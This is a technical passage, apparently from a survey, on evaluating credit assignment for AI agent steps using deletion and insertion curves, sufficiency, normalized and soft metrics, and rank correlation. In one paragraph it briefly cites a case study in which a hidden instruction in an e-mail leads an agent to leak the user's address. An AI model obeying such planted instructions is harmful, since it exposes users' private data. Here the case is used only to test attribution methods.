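Interpreting Q's area of 0.40 requires knowing what a random order would score. In the purchase run, the mean area over all 24 possible orders is 0.417, so Q is barely better than chance. A quarter of the orders put A first and score 0.20, five in twelve score 0.40, and a third score 0.60. Two thirds of random orders therefore do at least as well as Q. P has the best possible score, but a random order would match it one time in four, so a single short run can't show that P's method is good. Evaluators have to average over many runs, as *Deep interpretable architecture for plant diseases classification* (2019) did with the perturbation curves of its validation images.

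DeYoung and colleagues compared three ways of ranking input words on a set of commonsense questions, and they included a baseline averaged over ten sets of random scores. Attention weights, which are numbers inside the model that are often taken as a sign of importance, agreed best with the words people had marked. Their comprehensiveness of 0.080 might have looked like a modest success without the baseline, but random scores reached 0.072. LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered inputs, agreed less well with people but had a comprehensiveness of 0.223.

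The baseline also has to come from the same run, agent and removal rule. Suppose the complete run succeeds with probability 0.3, the empty one with probability 0.2, and removing a step never raises success. Every removal order then produces an area between 0.2 and 0.3, so the best and worst credit look almost alike. Both would also look better than perfect credit for the purchase run if that run's success probability never fell below 0.4.

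### What a small area rewards

A small area rewards a method for finding, early in its ranking, a set of steps whose loss breaks the run. In the purchase run nothing else matters. If the run breaks at the $m$-th removal, the area is

$$0.1+0.8\times\frac{m-\tfrac12}{4}$$

which gives 0.20, 0.40 or 0.60 for $m=1$, 2 or 3. The formula has no term for the size of the credits. P could give the login a credit of 0.26 or 0.97, and as long as A stayed first, the area would be 0.20.

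The order of the steps after the collapse doesn't affect the score either. P's misplaced credit for the help page doesn't change its score, because the run has already failed when the evaluator removes that step. Ranking the steps by their Shapley values also gives 0.20.

When two steps back each other up, they affect the curve only once both are removed. Removing B alone leaves success at 0.9, so ranking this useful step first does not improve Q's score. A method that ranked the steps B, C, D, A would also score 0.40, even though it puts the login last, because removing both sources of the code breaks the run just as removing the login does. If A is removed first, the run has already failed, so the curve cannot show the effect of removing B and C.

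Success can also recover as more steps are skipped, which makes the early part of a curve harder to interpret. In one run from Wen and colleagues, the agent wanders from an open cabinet into the bathroom and back before taking some clothes. Suppose a credit method ranks the walk back first and the walk to the bathroom second. Skipping only the walk back makes success fall from 1 to 0, but skipping both walks restores it to 1. The early drop occurs because only half of the detour was skipped, so it doesn't show that the agent needed either half.

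Evaluators still have a good reason to give the early part of the curve more weight, because the inputs there are closer to the original. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), a study of explanations for image classifiers, prefers deletion to insertion for this reason. Removing one or two steps from an agent's run likewise leaves a transcript that an agent might have produced. When only two of 30 steps are left, the transcript may be unlike anything in the model's training. Zaman and Belinkov warn that a classifier's output can drop because the input is unfamiliar, not because important words are missing. An evaluator can limit the problem by stopping the curve early, for instance after removing a fifth of the steps.

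According to the same study of image explanations, deletion favours methods that sharply pick out a few important regions. For step credit, it therefore favours methods that rank the top steps correctly, even if their ordering of the rest is close to arbitrary.

### Signed credit, ties and long steps

Steps can differ in size and have equal credits, unlike pixels, which are all the same size and usually have different values in a heat map. An evaluator therefore has to make several choices that can change the score.

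Many methods give negative credit to steps that made success less likely. Suppose the purchase run has a fifth step, E, that applies an expired voucher and lowers success from 0.9 to 0.7, and a method assigns A 0.7, B 0.5, C 0.5, D 0.2 and E −0.9. Sorting by signed credit removes A first and E last, and the area under the curve is 0.16. Sorting by absolute credit removes E first, which raises success to 0.9 before the removal of A lowers it, and the area doubles to 0.32. The method's credit for A and E was correct, so sorting by absolute credit penalizes it for a correct answer. For a successful run, the deletion order should follow signed credit.

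Absolute values are appropriate for other purposes. *My FAULT* (2026), which trains agents on their own diagnoses of failed runs, uses them to measure how evenly a method spreads its credit over the steps. Evaluators should still report whether they used signed or absolute values, because the choice can greatly affect the results. Zaman and Belinkov tested how consistently explanations rank the words of a sentence and of its translation. For one gradient-based method, the average correlation was 0.06 when they averaged the signed values for each word and 0.72 when they used a measure of magnitude.

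Tied credit is also common. GRPO gives every step the same credit, which implies no order, but most sorting programs will leave the steps in the order they happened. In the purchase run this is A, B, C, D, which scores 0.20, the best possible area. A program that reversed the ties would remove D, C, B, A and score 0.60, the worst possible area. The fair score is the average over random orders of the tied steps, which for uniform credit is the random baseline, 0.417. Methods that label each step as necessary or redundant, or that penalize only a few steps, leave large tied groups and need the same averaging.

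Steps also differ in length. A click may take up ten words of the transcript and the web page it opens ten thousand. If the evaluator deletes text, removing a long step disturbs the transcript much more than removing a short one, whatever either contributed. Plotting the curve against the share of text removed, as *ERASER* does for words, shows the difference in length but can reverse the result. With equal steps, P scored 0.20 and the order B, C, D, A scored 0.40. If the login page fills 70% of the purchase transcript and each other step 10%, P scores 0.38 and the other order 0.22. Most of P's new area is an artefact, because the trapezoid rule joins the scores before and after the login's removal with a sloping line, although nobody measured success in between.

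Plotting against the number of steps removed is usually better for agents, because an evaluator removes each step as a whole. The methods being compared must then use the same steps. Chenchen Zhang's survey separates methods that credit a segment of reasoning from those that credit a complete response or tool call. To compare a method of each kind, an evaluator would first have to add up the credit of the segments within each response or call.

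### When the run has already failed

A run that has no chance of success can't get worse. Its comprehensiveness is zero or negative for every $k$, and the smallest deletion area goes to credit that never finds the mistake. The evaluator therefore has to sort the steps from the most blamed to the least and measure whether removing them rescues the run:

$$\mathrm{RESCUE}_k=v(N\setminus T_k)-v(N)$$

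Here $T_k$ contains the $k$ steps with the lowest credit, and a larger value is better.

Suppose an agent had to buy one item, but step F put a second copy in the basket. The run also contains the login A, the search B and the help page D. The run succeeds with probability 0.9 if it keeps A and B but not F, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. Removing F first raises the success probability from 0.1 to 0.9, so $\mathrm{RESCUE}_1=0.8$. The curve falls again when the evaluator removes the login or the search, so its area depends partly on steps that had nothing to do with the failure. Removing F and then A gives an area of 0.30. Removing D and then F, followed by the two useful steps, also gives 0.30, although that ranking puts the help page ahead of the step that caused the failure. $\mathrm{RESCUE}_k$ for one or two steps is more informative than the whole area.

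The recorded outcome isn't enough to decide which score to use. The original purchase run succeeds with probability 0.9, so one execution in ten fails by chance. When that happens, $v(N)$ is still 0.9 and the ordinary deletion curve works. An evaluator who relied on the recorded failure would look for a mistake in the steps when there is none.

If the agent chooses its later steps again, success can also rise because it gets another attempt. If an agent solves a task 40% of the time, about 40% of its failed runs will succeed when restarted from the beginning, whichever step the evaluator removed. The proper comparison is with continuations from the same point with nothing removed.

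Deletion can't test the credit assigned for a failure caused by something the agent didn't do. *DRACO* (2026) asks a language model which steps caused a run to pass or fail each item on a checklist. If the agent failed because it never took a necessary action, the model is instructed to blame the step where the agent should have acted. This may be sensible for training, but deleting that step doesn't supply the missing action. Only replacing the step with the right action could test such credit.

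### Optimizing the area directly

One could train a method to produce a small deletion area. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) does something close to this for image classifiers. It trains a network to rank pixels. Each training step picks a random number $k$, keeps only the top $k$ pixels and rewards the network if the classifier's prediction stays the same. The paper scores the rankings by the area under the insertion curve, which is measured while adding pixels instead of removing them, minus the deletion area. On 1,000 images and four classifiers, the method averaged 0.494, compared with 0.422 for *RISE*, but it came fifth on one classifier.

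Their theory explains what the best possible order guarantees. Let $S_k^*$ be the best set of $k$ features to keep. They assume monotonicity, which means that the best sets are nested:

$$S_k^*\subset S_{k+1}^*$$

An order can then begin with the best single feature, add the one that completes the best pair, and so on. No other order can do better at any size, so this one has the largest area. Conversely, if an order has the largest area, its first k features are the best set of size k for every k, so a single ranking is enough to choose which features to keep, however many that is.

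Møller and colleagues call monotonicity "arguably unrealistic for many real world models". They don't need it to train their network, but they argue that anyone who reports a single ranking implicitly assumes it. Their argument applies to step credit, which is a single ranking. For the usual deletion curve, the corresponding assumption is that the most damaging set of steps to remove at each size contains the most damaging set at every smaller size. Redundant steps can violate this assumption.

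In a version of the purchase where the agent is already logged in, steps B and C both find the product code, and a new step G chooses a delivery slot. Success is 0.9 with a code and G, 0.4 with a code but without G, and 0.1 without a code. The most damaging single step to remove is G, but the most damaging pair is B and C, so no order can start with both the most damaging step and the most damaging pair. Orders that start with G have the smallest area, 0.433, but after two removals they leave success at 0.4, while removing B and C would have lowered it to 0.1. A method trained only to minimize the area would therefore learn to put G first, and its top two steps would not be the pair whose removal lowers success most.

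The study also states an identity between the two areas:

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{ins}}=1-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{del}}$$

This apparent equivalence between deletion and insertion depends on an unusual definition of deletion. The text describes removing the most relevant features first, but the formula keeps the $d-i$ most relevant of $d$ features after $i$ removals, so it removes the least relevant first. It also records the loss in the prediction instead of what remains. Removing features from the bottom of the ranking produces the same sets as adding them from the top, in reverse order. The areas under the two curves therefore add up to 1, provided that both curves hide features in the same way.

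The usual deletion curve removes the most important steps first, so an insertion curve passes through the same sets of steps only if it adds the least important steps first. Adding P's steps in the order C, B, D, A gives success probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, which is P's deletion curve in reverse, with the same area of 0.20. The usual insertion curve adds A first and then D, and the set of just those two steps never occurs on P's deletion curve. A good score on one of the usual curves therefore doesn't guarantee a good score on the other.

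Two practical results carry over to agents more easily. First, changing how pixels were hidden changed the scores a great deal but not the ranking of the methods. On one classifier, the trained method scored 0.466 with the hidden pixels blacked out and 0.261 with them blurred, and it beat both *RISE* and a gradient-based method both times. Removal rules for agents differ more than blacking out and blurring do, so the ranking may be less stable for agents. Second, the study shows that an evaluator can estimate the area under the curve from a random sample of points. By its bound, measuring 50 of the 100 points for a 100-step run would put the estimate within 0.2 of the curve's true average height at least 99.9% of the time, if each measured probability were exact.

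### How researchers have tested agent credit so far

No published study appears to draw deletion curves for redistributed agent credit. Researchers have mostly tested such credit against labels or by its effect on training. When they do remove something, they tend to use the result to compute the credit rather than to check it.

*The Why Behind the Action* is a good example of the last case. In it, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain why an agent took a particular final action. They reveal the run to the model one component at a time, where a component is a message, a thought, a tool result or a retrieved memory. The score of a component is the increase in the log-probability of the final action when it appears:

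$$g_i=\log p(a_T\mid C_{\le i})-\log p(a_T\mid C_{\le i-1})$$

This has the same form as RUDDER's credit, but uses the probability of an action instead of a predicted return. They then score each sentence in the highest-scoring components by adding two quantities. The first is the drop in log-probability when they delete the sentence, which is comprehensiveness for a single sentence. The second is the log-probability with only that sentence minus the log-probability with the full context.

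The component scores are checked through case studies from eight runs. In one run, an e-mail contains a hidden instruction to send the user's address to a stranger, and the agent obeys. The tool result containing the e-mail receives the highest score, which is plausible. A deletion test would remove that result, let the agent continue and count how often it still leaked the address.

To check the sentence scores, five people marked the sentences most likely to have driven each action, and Qian and colleagues kept only those that all five marked. The top-ranked sentence was among them 93.75% of the time, compared with 81.25% for a method that uses only the effect of deleting a sentence. These percentages correspond to 15 and 13 hits out of 16, so the difference may be two cases. They measure plausibility, meaning agreement with people. A deletion test wouldn't be fully independent of the score,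 which already includes the effect of deleting each sentence alone. It would be informative mainly when two or more sentences are deleted together.

Papers on training agents use other substitutes. *My FAULT* takes 300 failed runs and asks a separate language model for the earliest step whose correction would most likely have turned the failure into a success. This defines the step by an intervention, but the model only reads the transcript, and nobody carries out the correction. GRPO, which gives every step in a run the same credit, did about as well as chance at identifying the chosen step. GiGPO, a training method that gives steps separate credit, matched the chosen step in 21 runs, and its most penalized step usually came several steps too late.

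*Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) scores steps on benchmarks for locating errors and reports that training on ALFWorld with its credit took over a third fewer environment steps than GRPO. It also includes a useful check that the credit doesn't merely repeat the outcome, in which an action that had no effect received the same score in won and lost runs. Credit could pass this check and still rank the effective steps wrongly.

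Wen and colleagues come closest to a deletion curve, since they remove steps and replay the rest. They use the results as labels to train a model that predicts which steps are redundant, then delete those steps from old runs and execute the shortened versions to obtain new rewards. Each execution measures success after removing the steps with the *least* credit, so it tests whether those steps were redundant, but not how the necessary steps rank among themselves.

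Replays in ALFWorld take little compute and always give the same result, so a deletion curve for a 30-step run needs only 30 of them. Compute therefore doesn't explain the absence of deletion curves in this setting. Steps that only gather information would still need a different removal rule.

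## Insertion curves and sufficiency

An insertion curve plots the probability of success as an evaluator adds steps back to an empty run, in order from most credit to least. Good credit scores rank the steps the run needs first, so the probability rises early and the area under the curve is large. Sufficiency is the drop in the probability of success when the evaluator keeps only the top k steps, for one chosen k.

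### Building a run from its top steps

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the insertion metric alongside the deletion metric, both for images. In a run of $n$ steps, $T_k$ is the set of the $k$ steps with the most credit. The evaluator measures $v(T_k)$ for every $k$ from 0 to $n$ and computes the area under the curve with the trapezoidal rule, as for the deletion curve.

Credit determines which steps enter the run, but those steps should still execute in their original order. Even if the search has more credit than the login, the login should come first in the run at $k=2$.

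DeYoung and colleagues defined sufficiency alongside comprehensiveness. For step credit it is

$$\mathrm{SUFF}_k=v(N)-v(T_k)$$

When insertion and sufficiency use the same removal rule, the height of the insertion curve at $k$ is $v(N)-\mathrm{SUFF}_k$, so the curve also gives sufficiency at every $k$. A larger insertion area is better, but a lower sufficiency is better, because it means that keeping only the $k$ chosen steps loses little value.

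In the purchase run, P adds the steps in the order A, D, B, C, while Q adds them in the order B, A, C, D.

| Steps kept | Success, P's order | $\mathrm{SUFF}_k$ for P | Success, Q's order | $\mathrm{SUFF}_k$ for Q | Mean success, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.367 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 |
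| 4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

The insertion area is $(0.1+0.1+0.5+0.9)/4=0.40$ for P and $(0.1+0.5+0.9+0.9)/4=0.60$ for Q. The mean over random orders is 0.417, so P, which had the best possible deletion area, is slightly worse than chance on insertion. Q has the best possible insertion area, although one in three random orders matches it. At $k=1$ both credits have a sufficiency of 0.8, because no single step is enough for this run to succeed. At $k=2$ P's sufficiency is still 0.8 and Q's is 0.

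The original image metrics used different removal rules for deletion and insertion. Petsiuk and colleagues replaced deleted pixels with a constant value, but started insertion from a blurred copy of the image. They blurred it to reduce false evidence, since an oval patch on a plain canvas can look like a balloon to the classifier whatever the patch contains. They also noted that the blurred start gave every method a higher score. An evaluator who used two removal rules for agents could no longer treat comprehensiveness and sufficiency as two views of the same run.

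### What a large area rewards

A large area rewards a method for assembling, early in its ranking, a small set of steps that succeeds without the others. If the purchase run first works when the $m$-th step enters, its area is

$$0.9-0.8\times\frac{m-\tfrac12}{4}$$

Insertion can therefore give a redundant step full credit. Removing B alone has no effect on success, but Q ranks it first without losing any insertion area, because B and the login together are enough for success. P ranks the login first, which is indispensable but doesn't raise the insertion curve until a source of the product code is added. P adds the useless help page before that source, which delays success by one place and reduces its insertion area by 0.20. This mistake didn't affect P's deletion area.

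Once the run succeeds, the order of the remaining steps doesn't affect the score. The order B, A, D, C also scores 0.60, although it ranks the second source of the code below the help page.

When a run has many necessary steps, the score depends heavily on the one ranked lowest. In the household example from Wen and colleagues, the agent spends four steps on two empty drawers and six on fetching, cleaning and placing the knife. If the evaluator replays only the kept actions, success is 0 until all six knife steps are present and 1 afterwards. The best possible insertion area is 0.45. A method that ranks five of the six at the top and the other at the bottom scores 0.05, the same as a method that ranks all six below the drawer steps.

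Even ranking steps by their exact Shapley values doesn't guarantee a large area. Suppose a run needs a product code and a delivery address, and finds each of them twice. The four steps have equal Shapley values. With the same success probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, an order that starts with both sources of the code makes the run work at the third step and scores 0.40, while an order that starts with one source of each scores 0.60. Step credit can't encode that the second step should supply a different item from the first, so the evaluator can only average over the tied orders, which gives 0.533.

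According to *Making Sense of Dependence*, insertion favours spread-out heat maps for images because they add relevant secondary information earlier. For agents, a method that spreads credit over different parts of a task may likewise assemble a working set of steps sooner than one that concentrates credit on several attempts at the same part. Spreading credit over useless steps wouldn't help, because the advantage comes from covering the task's different needs.

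### Why a few steps are hard to keep alone

A text classifier can compute a probability for each label from only three words of a review, even though the input is unnatural. But three steps from the middle of an agent's run may be impossible to execute. "Clean the knife" does nothing if the agent hasn't picked up a knife, and a click on "confirm order" has no target if the basket is empty. Most points on an insertion curve leave out many steps, so missing preconditions affect far more of the curve than of the early part of a deletion curve.

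An evaluator can avoid impossible actions by keeping the steps as text and letting the agent continue, but the transcript may then not match the environment. Suppose the transcript contains only the step that added an item to the basket, and the evaluator has restarted the shop. The agent reads that the item is in the basket, goes to the checkout and finds the basket empty. If the agent fails, the cause may be this mismatch rather than a lack of useful steps.

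Replaying the recorded actions keeps the environment consistent, but it can make reading steps look unnecessary, because later actions may already contain what the agent learned from them. Credit that ranked every reading step last would then get a good area under the insertion curve, even though the agent could not have chosen those later actions without reading.

A fresh continuation has a different problem, because a capable agent may not need any of the recorded steps. With an empty history, the agent does the task from the beginning, so $v(\varnothing)$ is its ordinary success rate.

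Suppose the agent in the purchase example can repeat some of the missing steps, which raises the lower success probability from 0.1 to 0.8, while the probability with a working set stays at 0.9. P's insertion area becomes 0.8375 and Q's becomes 0.8625, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.20 to 0.025. At $k=2$, P's sufficiency improves from 0.8 to 0.1. Its top two steps now look almost sufficient, although the agent succeeds just as often with no history.

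The compressed score is also harder to measure. With 100 executions of each set of steps, the difference between success rates of 0.8 and 0.9 has a standard error of 0.05, so the whole range of the score is only two standard errors wide.

*Stop When Memory Suffices* (2026) builds training examples for a model that decides whether an agent's memory contains enough evidence to answer a question. Examples labelled sufficient keep all the required steps and add random distractors from the same trajectory. For examples labelled insufficient, the procedure tests each candidate on several models and discards it if any of them still answers correctly. Evaluators of step credit could similarly exclude runs that the agent can complete from an empty history, provided they report how many they excluded. The remaining runs would be harder than average, so the results might not hold for easy tasks.

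### Normalizing by the empty run

Another way to handle a high $v(\varnothing)$ is to divide by the distance between the empty and the complete run. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, use a normalization of this kind by Carton and colleagues. In the notation for step credit, they first turn sufficiency round so that higher is better:

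$$S_k=1-\max(0,\mathrm{SUFF}_k),\qquad S_0=1-\max\bigl(0,\,v(N)-v(\varnothing)\bigr)$$

The normalized sufficiency (NS) and comprehensiveness (NC) are then

$$\mathrm{NS}_k=\frac{S_k-S_0}{1-S_0},\qquad \mathrm{NC}_k=\frac{\max(0,\mathrm{COMP}_k)}{1-S_0}$$

For their text classifiers, the empty input is a sequence of zeros. If the complete run does better than the empty one and at least as well as the shortened ones, the formulas simplify to

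$$\mathrm{NS}_k=\frac{v(T_k)-v(\varnothing)}{v(N)-v(\varnothing)},\qquad \mathrm{NC}_k=\frac{v(N)-v(N\setminus T_k)}{v(N)-v(\varnothing)}$$

An NS of 0 means the kept steps do no better than an empty run, and an NS of 1 means they do as well as the complete run. At $k=2$, P scores 0 and Q scores 1, whether $v(\varnothing)$ is 0.1 or 0.8. Rescaling the insertion areas the same way gives 0.375 for P and 0.625 for Q in both cases.

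Normalization restores the scale but magnifies sampling error when $v(N)$ and $v(\varnothing)$ are close. If $v(\varnothing)=0.8$ and $v(N)=0.9$, dividing by their difference of 0.1 multiplies the error in $v(T_k)$ by ten. With 100 executions, a standard error of 0.04 becomes 0.4 on a scale whose useful range is 0 to 1. The denominator is uncertain too, and the score is undefined if the complete and empty runs succeed equally often. Evaluators should report $v(N)$ and $v(\varnothing)$ next to any normalized score.

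Replacing negative drops with zero also hides useful information about agents. In the earlier example with an expired voucher, the complete run succeeds with probability 0.7, but a run with only the login and the search succeeds with probability 0.9. The simplified formula gives an NS of 1.33, which shows that the shorter run is better, while the original formula caps NS at 1.

### Using the size of the credit

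Sufficiency and comprehensiveness depend only on which steps are in the top $k$, not on their exact credits. Zhao and Aletras object that two explanations can therefore get the same score even when they give the selected words very different importance. Like Zaman and Belinkov, they also worry that shortened inputs are unfamiliar to the classifier.

Their soft versions, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, use the importance scores as probabilities. The model represents each word as a list of numbers. Soft-NS keeps each number with a probability equal to the word's importance, and Soft-NC removes each number with that probability. The evaluator then applies the same formulas as before to the altered text.

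They tested the metrics on four text-classification tasks by counting how often each one ranked a real explanation above random importance scores. Soft-NC did so 52.9% of the time, compared with 39.4% for ordinary NC, and Soft-NS did so 46.2% of the time, compared with 34.9% for NS. The soft metrics were better in 16 of 18 comparisons, but the absolute rates are poor, and only Soft-NC exceeded the 50% expected from a coin toss. Ties count as failures, which may partly explain the low rates, since replacing negative drops with zero can produce many ties.

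Soft metrics also introduced a new bias toward methods whose scores are high on average. These methods keep more of the input, so their sufficiency can improve without a better choice of words. Huang and Chan (2026) showed this in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, using film reviews and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Random scores kept an expected 80 words and had a Soft-NS of 0.132. Six established methods kept between 8 and 21 words and scored at most 0.089. Only Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, did better than random, with 0.138, and it kept 62 words.

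Their remedy, π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, makes every method keep the same expected share π of the input. It raises each importance score $s_i$ to a power α, chosen separately for each explanation of $m$ words so that

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

The transformed scores become the probabilities of keeping a word, or of removing it for π-Soft-NC. Huang and Chan measure how far the model's probabilities for the next word move, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. With $\Delta_{\text{keep}}$, $\Delta_{\text{remove}}$ and $\Delta_0$ as the distances after keeping the important words, removing them and blanking the entire input, the scores are

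$$\text{π-Soft-NS}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta_0-\Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0},\qquad \text{π-Soft-NC}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}$$

Higher is better for both. They repeat the measurement for π from 0.05 to 0.95, average 15 random maskings at each value and report the area under the resulting curve.

One evaluation compared Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention, with other methods on three classification and two text-generation datasets, using Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B. Grad-ELLM had the highest average π-Soft-NC on all three models, but no method led consistently on π-Soft-NS. On the 70B model, Grad-ELLM's π-Soft-NC was only slightly higher than attention's (0.420 against 0.416), and it ranked fifth of eight on π-Soft-NS.

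On the two smaller models, Grad-ELLM had the highest average π-Soft-NC, with 0.919 and 0.520 compared with 0.887 and 0.517 for the next best method. Its larger lead, on the first of these models, depends on one dataset, BoolQ. Every method scored above 1.5 there because removing words changed the predictions more than blanking the whole input did. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM would fall to fourth place on that model. A normalized score can still become very large and dominate an average, even when the metric controls how much input each method keeps.

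Huang and Chan also ran ordinary deletion and insertion tests on the two smaller models, measuring how often the predicted label changed. With this measure, a better method has a higher deletion area and a lower insertion area, the reverse of the usual scoring. Grad-ELLM came second on deletion with Llama and third with Mistral. On insertion it beat only random scores and ReAGent, which uses another language model to replace words.

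They attribute the weaker result to Grad-ELLM's dense heat maps, where many words have similar scores and a little noise can change their order. They also interpret the π-Soft results as evidence that Grad-ELLM covers the relevant words broadly but identifies the most important ones less precisely. Broad coverage could help deletion, while insertion depends on ranking the right few words first. But noise in the order should harm deletion too, so density alone doesn't explain the difference. This explanation also fits poorly with the image results in *Making Sense of Dependence*, where spread-out maps did better on insertion.

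The same idea works for agents if the evaluator keeps each whole step with a probability based on its credit, since part of a click can't be removed. In the purchase run, P and Q both sum to 1 over four steps, so using the credits directly as probabilities keeps one step on average. Average success is then 0.181 for P, 0.246 for Q and 0.188 for uniform credit. If the evaluator adjusts the powers to keep half the steps on average, the values are 0.49, 0.50 and 0.40. P goes from slightly worse than uniform credit to clearly better, so testing only one value of π can be misleading.

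Credits that share out a reward of 1 over $n$ steps have a mean of $1/n$. If none is negative, all methods compared on the same run keep one step on average, even without Huang and Chan's correction. This average stays at one however long the run is, so long runs still need the correction to keep enough steps for success to be possible. Negative credits would first need converting to values between 0 and 1.

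### Executing a shortened run or judging one

Two systems built to save computing costs also reduce runs to a smaller set of steps. One is *EchoPath* (Zhao, Shanmugham and colleagues, 2026), which was developed for agents that operate desktop software. After a successful run, a language model drops exploratory and redundant actions and keeps the others in order, which removes about 30% of the steps. When the task comes up again, EchoPath replays the shortened sequence and finds each button by comparing a stored picture of it with the current screen.

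On 159 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, EchoPath with the Codex agent succeeded on 145, or 91.2%. The replays ran at a different screen resolution from the original runs, so copying the old click positions would not have worked. The result suggests that most of the shortened sequences kept what the tasks needed.

EchoPath's replays of the shortened runs measure sufficiency imperfectly, because EchoPath can call on the agent to find a missing button or replan the task. The median replay used about 20,000 tokens, compared with 572,000 for the first run, so the typical replay probably needed little new planning. Some used more than 200,000 tokens and may have succeeded largely because of the agent's help. A sufficiency test would disable this help and replay the unshortened runs too, since some of the 14 failures may come from misplaced clicks rather than missing steps.

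EchoPath also checks whether the current screen matches the conditions under which the stored actions worked. In a separate test, this check accepted 49 of 50 suitable starting screens but also 11 of 50 unsuitable ones. An insertion experiment that relied on this kind of check would sometimes run the kept steps in the wrong state.

*CRISP* (Mo, Yan and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, labels the important steps without executing the reduced run. It uses a large language model to read a search agent's run backwards from the answer and mark a step as critical if it contains necessary evidence or points directly to it, unless a later critical step already provides the same evidence. It then trains a smaller model to reproduce the labels and uses that model to reward agents for successful runs with fewer redundant steps.

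In the purchase run, this procedure would keep the e-mail in step C and drop the search in step B, because the e-mail comes later and contains the same code. It would probably also drop the login, because the login provides no evidence. The remaining steps might justify the choice of product, but they couldn't complete the purchase. A minimal chain of evidence is therefore different from a set of steps sufficient for success.

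In a separate check of the labels, Mo and colleagues took 100 runs on difficult academic questions, removed the final answers and let the same agent continue with search tools. It answered correctly in 35% of runs with the full history, 33% with only the critical steps and 27% with only the redundant ones. The six-point gap between critical and redundant steps is about one standard error if the two conditions are treated as independent samples, so it is weak evidence that the labels identify the more useful steps.

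The experiment had no empty-history condition, but the agent's ordinary accuracy on the full test set was 33.02%, so the critical steps alone did about as well as starting again. This is largely because the runs were a random sample that included failures. With the full history, the agent is only finishing its own runs, so on average it should succeed about as often as it does from scratch. Averaged over such a sample, $v(N)$ and $v(\varnothing)$ are nearly equal, and sufficiency has almost no range. Testing only the runs that originally succeeded would usually widen the range, because their histories are more likely to contain the evidence for a correct answer.

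## Rank correlation with measured step effects

Rank correlation measures how well the order of a run's steps by credit matches their order by step effect. It is 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when they are opposite, and 0 on average for random orders. Once deletion has broken the run or insertion has made it work, the order of the remaining steps no longer affects the curve, whereas rank correlation uses the whole ranking. But rank correlation needs a measured effect for every step, and the result depends heavily on which effect the evaluator measures.

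### Spearman's rho, Kendall's tau and ties

For Spearman's rho, the evaluator replaces the credits and the effects with their ranks. Steps with equal values share the average of the places they fill. In the purchase run, the removal effect is 0.8 for A and 0 for the other three steps, so A has rank 1 and B, C and D each have rank 3, the average of 2, 3 and 4. If $x_i$ is the rank of step $i$ by credit and $y_i$ its rank by effect, then

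$$\rho=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\,\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

Spearman's correlation is the Pearson correlation computed on ranks. A common shortcut uses only the squared differences between ranks, but it is exact only when no ranks are tied. For P it would give 0.8 instead of the correct 0.775.

Kendall's tau compares steps two at a time. A pair is concordant if credit and effect put the same step first, and discordant if they disagree. With $n_c$ concordant and $n_d$ discordant pairs out of $m=n(n-1)/2$, the version that allows for ties is

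$$\tau_b=\frac{n_c-n_d}{\sqrt{(m-t_x)(m-t_y)}}$$

where $t_x$ and $t_y$ are the numbers of pairs tied by credit and by effect.

Pearson correlation on the original values uses their sizes as well as their order. Top-1 agreement measures only whether the step with the most credit also has the largest effect. The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the credit rank of the step with the largest effect, and its average over many runs is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR).

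| Score | P, removal effects | Q, removal effects | P, Shapley values | Q, Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | 0.775 | 0.258 | 0.316 | 0.632 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.707 | 0.236 | 0.183 | 0.548 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.991 | 0.422 | 0.922 | 0.609 |
| Top-1 agreement | yes | no | yes | no |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

By both rho and tau, P agrees better with removal effects and Q agrees better with Shapley values. The credits are the same in both comparisons, so the choice of reference alone determines which scores higher. Removal effects tie B, C and D, so P is not penalized for ranking the help page above both sources of the product code. Shapley values rank both sources above the help page, so P has two pairs in the wrong order. Q has only one, because it ranks the search above the login.

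Pearson correlation is higher for P either way, because the login's value is so much larger than the others that giving it a large credit outweighs mistakes among the rest. Those mistakes don't affect top-1 agreement or reciprocal rank.

P's rho of 0.775 is the highest value that any ranking without ties can reach against these removal effects. Among such rankings, rho depends only on A's position. It is 0.775 when A is first, 0.258 when A is second, −0.258 when A is third and −0.775 when A is last. Only a credit that ranks A first and ties B, C and D can score 1.

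The ceiling is much lower in long runs where few steps matter. Suppose two steps out of 100 have equal effects and the other 98 have none. A ranking without ties that puts the two important steps first has a rho of 0.24. An evaluator should report the ceiling next to rho, or count only the pairs of steps whose effects differ. By that count, P orders all three pairs correctly for removal effects and three of five for Shapley values, while Q orders two of three and four of five.

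Real measurements rarely produce exact ties, because sampling error separates steps with the same true effect. If the measured effects of B, C and D fall in a random order below A's, P's rho ranges from 0.2 to 1 and averages 0.6, even though the credit stays the same.

### Counterfactual Shapley credit as a reference

The Shapley values in the table come from keeping some steps and dropping the others. Li and colleagues' counterfactual Shapley values instead measure how the return of a recorded run would have changed if a set $Z$ of its actions had come from a baseline policy:

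$$f(Z)=Y-Y_Z$$

Here $Y$ is the recorded return and $Y_Z$ is the return when the actions at the steps in $Z$ are replaced. The simulation goes through the run from the start and draws an action from the baseline policy at each step in $Z$. At every other step, it repeats the recorded action if the state still matches the recording, and otherwise draws one from the agent's own policy. It reuses the environment's recorded response whenever the state and action both match. Li and colleagues then apply the Shapley formula to $f$.

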